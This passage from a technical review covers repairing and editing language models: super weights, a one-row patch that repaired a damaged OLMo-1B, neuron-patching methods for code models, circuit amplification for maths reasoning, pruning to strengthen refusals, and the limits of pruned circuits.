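None of the studies described here makes the same corrections in all three ways. Wan and colleagues compare added neurons with weight edits but don't overwrite any neurons, while Pan and colleagues compare different ways of editing working ones. A fair comparison would give the overwritten and added neurons identical detectors and train all the edits on the same prompts and rewordings. It would then test other facts about the same subject and the same kind of fact about other subjects. Overwriting a neuron should differ from adding one only in that the old neuron is lost, so it would be more informative to compare either method with FiNE or NMKE on reworded prompts, at the same level of damage to unrelated answers.

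## Can a one-row patch repair a damaged model?

The edits described so far each correct one answer in a working model, but a small edit might also repair a model that has stopped working altogether. In December 2025, an independent researcher tried this on OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.3 billion parameters. The researcher broke the model by deleting a single weight, then trained one row of one weight matrix until the model produced sensible text again. The researcher interpreted this as the model rerouting the lost function through a new circuit.

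### Super weights

The deleted weight was a super weight, a single weight whose removal makes a model's output collapse. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports such weights in Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Phi-3 models. All of them are outgoing weights of feed-forward neurons, mostly in early layers, and most of the models have no more than three. The table shows the results for Llama-7B, with accuracy averaged over seven tests.

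| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 largest other weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, super activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The last row refers to the very large value that a super weight creates. Each entry of the residual stream is a channel, and a feed-forward block adds the following amount to channel r:

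yᵣ = Σₖ Vᵣₖ aₖ

Here aₖ is the activation of neuron k, and Vᵣₖ is its outgoing weight to channel r. On one token, usually the first, a single neuron has a far larger activation than the others, and its weight to one channel is also unusually large. The product of this activation and weight dominates the sum, so yᵣ ≈ Vᵣₖaₖ. Yu and colleagues call this value a super activation. It persists through the remaining layers because each layer only adds to the residual stream. Deleting the super weight in Llama-7B reduced the super activation by 75%.

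The same product makes super weights easy to find. Yu and colleagues run one prompt through the model and look for a layer where both the activations and the block's output spike. The position of the activation spike identifies the neuron, and the position of the output spike identifies the channel. They then set the weight that connects them to zero and repeat the search until the spikes subside.

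It is less clear why the model needs this value. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) reports that the weights that later layers use to read the stream barely respond to such massive activations. If so, the activations probably exert much of their influence through normalization. Suppose a token's vector has 2,048 entries of size 1, and one of them grows to 1,000. Normalization then divides the vector by about 22, so the large entry becomes 45 and the others shrink to 0.045. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* describes this effect, which makes the later layers' input at that token nearly the same in every text. Without the large value, the token's other entries would reach the later layers at full strength.

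Super activations explain only part of the damage. Yu and colleagues found that restoring the super activation without the super weight recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy. That figure may be too high, because two of the seven scores match the intact model's to two decimal places, possibly through a copying error. Without those two tests, the recovery is 31%. Measured by log perplexity, it is only 10%.

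Deleting the super weight also shifts probability towards very common words and punctuation. In Llama-7B, "the" became about twice as likely and commas about ten times as likely. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%, while the damaged model's most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%.

### Do all models have them?

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-1B, zeroing both known super weights raised perplexity from 13 to nearly 48,000. They also zeroed the two largest outgoing weights in each of five other models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and found no effect. They conclude that not every model depends on super weights. However, they chose these weights by size rather than by looking for activation spikes, so they may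 have missed the important ones.

Some independent evidence supports their conclusion. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that removing the strongest channel from Llama 3.1 8B reduced accuracy only slightly. Removing one channel from LLaDA-8B, a model that generates text by a different process, made it repeat the same tokens endlessly.

Models that divide their feed-forward blocks into many experts seem less vulnerable. In *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) found activation spikes in all four such models tested, but setting the suspected weights to zero stopped only Qwen3-MoE from producing coherent text. Qwen3-MoE's suspected weights were in the same three experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had identified as critical. Some spikes appeared with one demonstration prompt but not in the average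 over 100 varied prompts, so a search with a single prompt can produce false candidates.

### The repair of OLMo-1B

OLMo-1B has two known super weights, both in its second layer. They connect neurons 1710 and 8041 to channel 1764. The researcher set the first weight to zero and left the second unchanged. The damaged model completed "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in" with "the ocean" and soon began repeating itself.

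The researcher then froze every weight and added a trainable vector, Δ, to row 1764 of the outgoing weight matrix. Training took 400 steps on a laptop, with two passages of Wikipedia text per step. The optimizer adjusted Δ to reduce the KL divergence between the intact model's predictions and the patched model's. After training, the patched model placed Tokyo in Japan.

| Version of OLMo-1B | Loss | Perplexity | KL divergence from the intact model |
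|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.86 | 17.4 | 0 |
| One weight deleted | 7.97 | 2,884.3 | 5.03 |
| One weight deleted, row patched | 3.23 | 25.2 | 0.37 |

The researcher reported a recovery of 92.7%, which is the share of the added loss that the patch removed:

(7.97 − 3.23) / (7.97 − 2.86) = 4.74 / 5.11 ≈ 0.928

The small difference comes from rounding. This is an impressive result for 8,192 trainable numbers, about 0.0006% of the model, but the recovery percentage makes the repair look more complete than it is. The patched model's perplexity is still 45% above the original's, so it typically gives the correct next token about 31% less probability than the original does. Because the damage was so severe, even a model with a perplexity of 50 would count as 79% recovered. The patched model's KL divergence from the original is still 0.37, several hundred times the rough figure of 0.0008 for the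 single-neuron edits by Sutton and colleagues.

### A row is not a neuron

Patching a row is very different from overwriting a neuron. In the matrix of outgoing weights, each column holds one neuron's weights, and each row holds the weights from every neuron to one channel. In OLMo-1B, the matrix has 2,048 rows and 8,192 columns, according to Subramanian and colleagues.

| | Overwriting one neuron | Patching one row |
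|---|---|---|
| Weights changed | 6,144 (gate, "up" and outgoing) | 8,192 |
| Neurons whose output changes | 1 | Up to 8,192 |
| Channels the edit writes to directly | Up to 2,048 | 1 |
| Effect on when neurons in the block fire | The overwritten neuron gets a new trigger | None |

The patch adds Σᵢ Δᵢaᵢ only to channel 1764. It reweights the contributions of neurons that already fire, but it can't make a silent neuron fire. Training the patch can't bring a silent neuron into use either, because Δᵢ, like any outgoing weight, gets no gradient while neuron i is off.

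A reader asked what would happen if someone damaged and patched the model hundreds of times. The researcher guessed that it would eventually collapse, once it had no spare neurons left to repurpose. The experiment did not test this, and row patches do not use up neurons in that way. Repeated patches might still fail, but more likely because they would interfere with one another.

### Did the patch restore the deleted weight?

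The researcher concluded that the patch differed from the simplest repair, which would have set entry 1710 of Δ to the deleted value and left the rest at zero. There were three reasons for this conclusion. The cosine similarity between Δ and the original row was only about 0.13. Δ had a length of 3.01, compared with 1.14 for the original row. Performance also fell significantly when the researcher kept only the 16 largest entries of Δ.

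The patch's length is the clearest evidence that the patch did more than restore the one deleted weight. That weight was part of the original row, so it can't have been larger than 1.14, and a patch that only restored it would have been no longer than that.

The low cosine is weaker evidence, because it doesn't rule out that the patch restored the weight and also made other changes. Suppose entry 1710 of Δ equals the deleted weight w, and the rest of Δ is perpendicular to the original row. The cosine is then

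w² / (3.01 × 1.14)

This equals 0.13 if w is about 0.67. That weight is plausible, since Subramanian and colleagues put OLMo-1B's largest weights at 0.83. The researcher described the patch as orthogonal to the original row, but a cosine of 0.13 is about 12 times the typical value for two random vectors with 8,192 entries. Publishing the value of Δ at entry 1710 would settle the question.

The test with 16 entries shows that the finished patch relied on more than 16 neurons. It doesn't show that a repair needs more than 16, because the researcher cut down a finished patch instead of training a new one with only 16 entries.

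A long patch that looks unlike the original row can still have much the same effect. Suppose a block has three neurons, with activations (100, 20, 0) on the first token and (0, 1, 2) on an ordinary token. A row of (0.8, 0, 0) writes 80 on the first token and 0 on the other. If someone deletes the 0.8, a patch of (0, 4, −2) again gives 80 and 0. Its cosine similarity to the original row is zero, and it is more than five times as long. The patch rebuilds the missing signal from other neurons that fire on the same tokens, and it needs larger weights because their activations are weaker.

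Neuron 8041 could have contributed to such a repair in OLMo-1B, because its super weight was still in place and the patch could change it. If neuron 8041 is strongly active on the same token as neuron 1710, increasing its weight could replace part of the missing super activation. The value of Δ at entry 8041 would therefore be informative too.

In other circumstances, training does bring a super weight back. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (Zagitov, Miasnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that LoRA fine-tuning restored the super weight in LLaMA-2-7B to within 0.0001 of its original value. LoRA adds a trainable update to whole weight matrices, in a compact form that links the changes to different entries. The model, the damage and the training all differed from those in the OLMo experiment, so we can't tell which difference mattered. But this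 result is a reason not to assume that damaged models generally recover through other weights.

### The marine-life hypothesis

The researcher also looked at the tokens where the damaged model's predictions differed most from the original's. Many came from phrases about marine life, such as "American lobster", "North Sea" and "molluscs", and the damaged model sometimes repeated "mar". The researcher tentatively suggested that the deleted weight had supported a marine or coastal feature.

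A simpler explanation is that the test text itself contained many marine terms. It came from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles whose validation set begins with an article about the European lobster. If the researcher used text from the start of that set, marine terms would be prominent among the worst predictions no matter which weight was missing.

Other studies are also evidence against a feature tied to one subject. Subramanian and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages through OLMo-1B and found nine weight positions that produced the largest activation spikes in every passage. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations in Qwen3-4B appear on the first token across varied inputs. A marine feature should respond mainly to marine text. One could test the hypothesis by deleting the weight and comparing the damage on articles about lobsters with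 that on articles about an unrelated subject, such as railways.

### The missing controls

The experiment used one model, one deleted weight and one patched row. Work on weight-sparse models, in which most weights are zero, partly inspired the experiment, but the researcher did not trace a circuit in OLMo-1B before or after the repair. Several simple tests would make the result easier to interpret.

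| Missing test | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Train only entry 1710 | How much of the repair a single number can achieve |
| Train the row with entry 1710 fixed at zero | Whether other neurons can replace the deleted connection |
| Train another row, including one chosen at random | Whether the repair has to reach channel 1764 |
| Test on code, mathematics and other languages | Whether the repair works beyond encyclopedia text |
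| Repeat with different training text, random seeds and super weights | Whether the result is typical |

Patching a different row is the most important test of the rerouting claim. Row 1764 writes to the channel that lost its super activation, in the same block, so a patch there can replace the missing value directly, before any later layer runs. If patching a random row worked equally well, that would be stronger evidence that the model can use a different route.

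Experiments on undamaged models suggest that the choice of weights can matter more than their number. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 largest weights of OLMo-1B on school science questions, accuracy fell from 61% to 26%, about the level of guessing. Training the 8,192 largest, as many weights as the successful patch had, did no better. Training 4,096 randomly chosen outgoing weights raised accuracy to 64%, though they ran this version only once. Most of the largest weights were not super weights in the original sense, since Yu and colleagues found only two in this model.

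The repair also relied on something an editor would rarely have, an intact copy of the model. The researcher trained the patch to imitate that copy, which supplied a full set of target probabilities for every token. Anyone who has the intact model can repair the damage exactly by copying the deleted weight back. When a model has learned a fault during training, there is no intact version to imitate, and the editor doesn't know in advance which row to change.

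## Can editing a few neurons correct a fault the model learned?

A model may learn a fault in training, such as inventing names for programming functions or miscounting brackets in long lists. Such a fault can affect many inputs, so correcting it takes more than changing the answer to one prompt. But if a small circuit produces the faulty behaviour, changing a few of its neurons might correct all the cases at once.

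### What a repair has to show

To repair a circuit, an editor has to find the components that cause the error, change their weights, and show that the change worked. Showing that it worked takes several tests, because an edit can pass one and fail the others.

| Result needed | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The error disappears on the examples used for the repair | An edit that does nothing useful |
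| New examples of the same fault improve too | An edit that only memorized the examples |
| Unrelated outputs stay the same | An edit that pushes the model towards one answer everywhere |
| An equally large edit to random components works less well | A repair that did not depend on finding the circuit |

Pan and colleagues could make Llama 3 give new answers by editing randomly chosen neurons. Without a comparison with random neurons, then, a corrected answer is little evidence that the editor found the cause of the error.

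### How few neurons a circuit can have

Editing a few neurons can only work if few neurons matter. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the correct verb's lead in logits and kept the neurons with the highest scores. They then fixed all the other neurons at their average activations and measured how much of the lead remained:

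faithfulness = (lead with only the circuit − lead with no neurons) / (lead in the intact model − lead with no neurons)

"No neurons" means every neuron is fixed at its average. If the lead is 5 in the intact model, 1 with no neurons and 4.6 with only the circuit, the faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the circuit's neurons and leaves the others alone. Despite its name, its best value is 0, which means the rest of the model can't do the task without the circuit.

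About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200, or 0.04% of the model's 458,752 neurons, gave nearly perfect scores on both measures. However, the test intervened only on neurons, so the attention blocks could still contribute. The neurons were also densely connected, so changing one can affect many others. When Arora and colleagues removed connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

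Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. For this question, they found 257 neurons that noticeably influenced the output. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named the capitals of other states. Changing the activations of five of the six groups changed the model's top answer.

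Arora and colleagues took a single neuron from the group for saying a capital and multiplied its activation by factors between 0 and 2 on 50 questions about different cities. In most cases, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas".

### Steering is not yet a repair

These interventions are examples of steering, which changes activations while the model processes an input and leaves the weights unchanged. Steering is easy to make permanent. If a neuron has activation a and outgoing vector v, multiplying its activation by α makes it add (αa)v to the residual stream. Multiplying its outgoing weights by α instead has the same effect, because a(αv) = (αa)v.

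The permanent change has the same effect on the steered input, but it also acts on every other text that activates the neuron. For example, doubling the outgoing weights of a neuron that helps the model name capitals might correct some answers about capitals, but might also make the model name a capital when the user asked for a state. Arora and colleagues tested the neuron on questions about capitals, so we can't infer from their results how a permanent change would affect other text. Their experiment also used steering to make a model that answered correctly give wrong answers. This is good evidence that the neuron matters, but correcting a fault may be harder than causing one.

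### Patching neurons in code models

Several methods do change the weights permanently. Gu, Aleti and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Patching*, introduced one called MENT for models that write computer code. It treats each wrong next token as an error and corrects it as follows:

1. Score the neurons by combining their activations with gradients, and make a shortlist of ten.
2. Calculate a direction that leads from the wrong token towards the right one.
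3. Try adding this direction to each shortlisted neuron's outgoing weights, and keep the change that helps the right token most.
4. Repeat until the right token comes first. If changing five neurons is not enough, undo the changes and skip the error.

The patch replaces a neuron's outgoing weights v with (v + αs)/(1 + α), where s is a scaled direction and α sets the strength of the patch. The incoming weights stay the same, so the neuron fires on the same inputs as before, unlike the detectors of Sutton and colleagues, but its output now pushes towards the new token.

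MENT edited an average of one neuron for each error it fixed. In StarCoder2-3B, the share of correct tokens rose from 81.0% to 93.5% on lines of Python and from 61.9% to 86.1% on Bash commands. Gu and colleagues measured this on the same examples they used for the repair, so these figures don't measure accuracy on new examples.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*, replaced MENT with STAR, which can change many neurons and correct several errors together. Let a be the list of a block's activations and s the change that the block's output needs. STAR looks for changes to the outgoing weights that add up to s:

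Σₖ aₖΔₖ = s

Here Δₖ is the change to neuron k's outgoing vector. The smallest solution is Δₖ = aₖs/|a|², so each neuron's change is proportional to its activation. With activations (3, 4, 0), the changes are 3s/25, 4s/25 and 0. Multiplied by the activations, these changes add 9s/25 + 16s/25 = s to the output. STAR uses this solution to set the size of each weight's change and takes the direction from the gradient.

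The table shows the percentage of correct tokens after repair. The 2025 paper calls the older method MINT. Gradient descent here means ordinary training of all the neurons' outgoing weights.

| Method | CodeLlama-7B: Python | Assembly | Bash | OpenCoder-8B: Python | Assembly | Bash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 76.6 | 82.0 | 55.7 | 71.3 | 87.0 | 54.6 |
| MENT, one error at a time | 82.5 | 85.8 | 65.7 | 79.8 | 90.2 | 67.5 |
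| STAR, one error at a time | 94.7 | 91.4 | 92.1 | 95.0 | 99.0 | 92.0 |
| Gradient descent, several errors together | 90.9 | 81.6 | 81.0 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 |
| STAR, several errors together | 94.9 | 88.3 | 94.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 |

STAR was clearly better than gradient descent in CodeLlama, but the two were nearly tied in OpenCoder, so choosing particular neurons is not always an advantage. MENT also did worse in the 2025 study than in the 2023 tests, where it had raised CodeLlama's score on Bash commands to 80.9%. This may be partly because the 2025 study limited how far any method could change a weight. As in the earlier study, Gu and colleagues tested the models on the examples they had just repaired.

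### What the code patches did to other inputs

Both studies measured side effects with a set of 450 prompts, grouped by type of error. In one group, the model writes "return" where the test calls for another keyword, such as "break". The 2025 study scored each repair on nine related prompts, which needed the same correction, and 14 unrelated ones. The scores depend on how much the repair changed the gap in probability between the new token and the model's first choice. A high generalization score means a strong effect on related prompts, and a high specificity score means a weak effect on unrelated ones.

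| Method | CodeLlama-7B: generalization | Specificity | StarCoder2-7B: generalization | Specificity | OpenCoder-8B: generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MENT | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.001 | 1.000 |
| STAR, limited to very few neurons | 0.011 | 0.987 | 0.017 | 0.978 | 0.006 | 0.996 |
| STAR | 0.925 | 0.114 | 0.929 | 0.683 | 0.378 | 0.891 |
| Gradient descent | 0.988 | 0.039 | 0.959 | 0.336 | 0.904 | 0.525 |

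Patches to one or a few neurons had almost no effect on unrelated prompts, but they hardly affected related prompts either, so they corrected single cases of a fault rather than the fault itself. Broader edits did affect related prompts, but they usually changed unrelated ones more than the small patches did. In CodeLlama, the standard version of STAR affected unrelated prompts almost as strongly as related ones. The scores measure the size of the changes, so a generalization score of 0.925 does not mean that 92.5% of the related errors were corrected.

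The number of neurons edited also affected whether the repair worked. Gu and colleagues got their best results on Python with about 64 neurons in the most important layer. When they edited too few, CodeLlama did worse than before the repair.

In the 2023 study, Gu and colleagues compared the usual shortlist of neurons with one drawn at random. With the random shortlist, MENT still corrected all 450 errors in each of three models. But on related prompts in CodeLlama-7B, the correct token stayed about seven places from the top of the ranking on average, roughly where it was without a repair. With the usual shortlist, it was about three places from the top. Locating the neurons was therefore unnecessary for correcting one example, but it helped the correction carry over to related prompts.

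Some of this spread was unwanted. With the usual shortlist, the same token also moved by more than two places on unrelated prompts, compared with 0.01 for random neurons. A token can rise on related prompts only because the patch makes it more likely everywhere, which seems to have happened in one repair of StarCoder2-7B. The model wrote "script/to/script.sh" in a Bash command where the correct file path was "path/to/job.sh". After MENT edited the model to write "job", it produced "job/to/job.sh".

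### Correcting a step in mathematical reasoning

A mistake in a long calculation is harder to trace than one wrong token, because the error may have occurred many steps before the answer. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) first look for the token that led the model to the wrong answer. They collect a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem, then have the model complete longer and longer prefixes of one of them. If the model reaches the right answer from the first k − 1 tokens of the incorrect solution but not from the first k, token k is the pivotal token.

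One of the problems concerns 67 pupils, 38 of whom are girls. The two solutions first differ at a punctuation mark, which doesn't affect the answer. The important difference is the word after "6 girls were absent, but". The model reaches the right answer if it continues with "the", but not if it continues with "no".

The next step is to find components that favour the better continuation. The method gives every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and multiplies its output by 1 + m, so a value of 1 doubles the output. It does the same for parts of the attention heads. Training then adjusts the mask values to reduce

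−(logit of the desired token − logit of the undesired token) + λ Σ m

The second term penalizes large masks, so a component keeps a high value only if it clearly helps. Prakash and colleagues then discard the mask, train the weights of the selected components for up to 50 steps, and keep the version that does best on a separate set of problems.

Accuracy on GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems, rose by up to 11.4%. The smallest edit changed 1.59% of the components, and scores on three tests of general knowledge and truthfulness changed little. This is better evidence of a repair than the code results, because the test problems were not used for training. But both sets of problems came from the same 100 templates, so a test problem could differ from a training problem only in details such as names and numbers. The improvement might be smaller on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

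The edit is also much larger than a patch to one or two neurons. In a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B, 1.59% of the neurons would be about 7,300. Prakash and colleagues designed the method to strengthen computations the model can already do. They cite earlier studies in which fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing circuits rather than building new ones. A fault that arises because the model never learned the right procedure would probably need a different approach.

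### Removing weights to make a model refuse

Another possible repair is to remove the components that interfere with the right behaviour. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tried this on models that sometimes comply with harmful requests. They used matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts and measured how strongly each prompt pushed the model towards starting to refuse. They then looked for rows of weights that explained the difference within the pairs and set these rows to zero, without further training.

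Setting a row of gate or "up" weights to zero removes one neuron, but a row of outgoing weights, like the one patched in OLMo-1B, corresponds to one output channel, so setting it to zero stops every neuron in the block from contributing to that channel. The method can also remove rows from attention blocks.

The edited models refused requests involving hate and crime, seldom refused harmless ones and still wrote fluently. The effect also held on separate collections of harmful prompts. Removing the same number of random rows from each layer didn't have this effect, so it depended on which rows were removed, not just which layers they came from. Because setting weights to zero can't add a new computation, the refusals must have come from abilities the models already had.

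Two ways of scoring the rows selected largely different sets, yet removing either set made the models refuse. Eswar and colleagues therefore claim only that each set is sufficient, not that they found the one mechanism behind refusal. This may be enough to repair a model, but it isn't enough to explain how the model works.

They also found that a ranking of components can be consistent across samples and still be wrong. In Llama 3.1 8B, ranking rows by mean activation gave almost the same order with eight texts as with 128. But when they removed the 30% of rows that this method ranked lowest, perplexity reached about 140,000, compared with 66 when they removed the lowest 30% according to a combination of two attribution methods. An editor who gets the same neurons from several samples therefore has good reason to think the sampling is reliable, but not that the score picks out the right neurons.

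### Do pruned circuits exist in the full model?

Many searches for circuits prune as much of the model as possible while keeping its performance on one task, and treat what is left as the circuit. The remaining parts might do the task differently from the full model, so an edit based on them could fail.

The most readable circuits come from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes its role easier to follow. On 20 simple tasks, the circuits found by pruning these models were about 16 times smaller than those found in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

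One circuit determines whether quoted text closes with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first feed-forward block detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes the two types. An attention head in a later layer finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and individual channels) and nine connections. Gao and colleagues report that, across their circuits, the model could still do the task when they fixed everything outside the circuit at its average, but did much worse when they removed only the circuit.

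In February 2026, a researcher who had replicated the main results published evidence that such circuits can be misleading. The researcher trained similar models on simple stories and pruned them for tasks such as choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. There was no reason for the model to have learned this rule, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task needed about ten nodes. Pruning can therefore build a new behaviour from the model's parts as well as isolate an existing one.

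Pruning also changed how the models worked. In one full model, an attention head concentrated on the name in the sentence, but in the pruned version it spread its attention evenly and relied on signals that were strong only at names. In another case, a component distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model but not in the full one, so editing it in the full model would probably not correct mistakes with question marks.

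The pruned circuits could also behave differently on new sentences. The researcher pruned them using only sentences that named one man and one woman, where the correct pronoun matched the first name. A circuit can get all of these right by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender, but this rule fails when both people have the same gender. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%, while many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability close to zero.

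Such failures can occur when a test removes two parts with opposite effects together. Their effects cancel, so both parts look unnecessary, even though removing either one alone would change the output. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) use a stricter test, which searches for the combination of full or partial removals of supposedly unnecessary parts that changes the output most, and requires the output to stay nearly the same even then.

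These findings cast more doubt on some small circuits than on others. The replication mostly set removed parts to zero, while Gao and colleagues fixed their activations at their averages, which the researcher thought might give more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this is an imperfect test. The researcher also expected attribution-based methods to do better, because they don't search directly for the combination of parts with the lowest loss. Arora and colleagues used such a method, but this expectation still needs testing.

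The best reply is to use the circuit to predict how the full model will behave. One circuit that Gao and colleagues studied determines whether a list ends with one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. The circuit should therefore mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

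A repair can provide the same kind of evidence. If an edit to the full model corrects new cases and leaves other cases unchanged, the circuit was accurate enough for that purpose, even if the model can reach the same answer in other ways. But knowing the cause of a fault does not guarantee that editing a few neurons can correct it. In the bracket example, the problem is how an attention head calculates an average, so the obvious repair would change the head, not a neuron. Gao and colleagues used their understanding to trick the model and did not try to repair it.

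### Editing parts that are not neurons

A circuit's natural parts may not be neurons. Braun and colleagues split each weight matrix into a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction. A piece can include weights from many neurons, and one neuron's weights can be divided among several pieces. Training encourages a split in which only a few pieces matter for any given input. They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

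Braun and colleagues then used what they had learned to edit the weights by hand, rewriting the part of the computation that predicts emoticons. They present this as a proof of concept. It is closer to repairing a circuit than steering is, because the change is permanent and is based on an account of what the weights do. But the model they edited is more than 100 times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B, and predicting emoticons is a much narrower task than reasoning or writing code.

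### Why these repairs pass over silent neurons

All the neuron-level repairs described here change or remove neurons that are already active. None of them brings a dead neuron into a faulty circuit, and the way they choose neurons makes this almost impossible. MENT and STAR change only outgoing weights, which have no effect while the neuron's activation is zero. The mask used by Prakash and colleagues doubles activations, which leaves a zero activation at zero. Removing a dead neuron, as Eswar and colleagues' method could do, also changes nothing. In models with smooth activation functions, the activations of quiet neurons are not exactly zero, but their influence is usually too small for these methods to select them.

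A dead neuron can still take part in a circuit. The output of a feed-forward block is a sum over its neurons, so their order makes no difference. If an editor copies all the weights of a working neuron into a dead neuron in the same block and then deletes the original, the model behaves exactly as before on any input where the dead neuron was inactive. The difficulty is therefore knowing which weights to write when no existing neuron does the job correctly.

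The incoming weights would have to make the neuron respond to the whole class of inputs that trigger the fault, whereas the detectors of Sutton and colleagues respond to only one prompt each. The outgoing weights would have to supply a signal that the rest of the circuit can use. Weight-sparse models would be convenient for trying this, because Gao and colleagues report that their training method leaves many dead neurons, and they have published the models with the pruned circuits. An editor could, for example, write a new detector into a dead neuron so that the quotation circuit handles a type of quotation mark it does not yet handle, then test the full model on new text.
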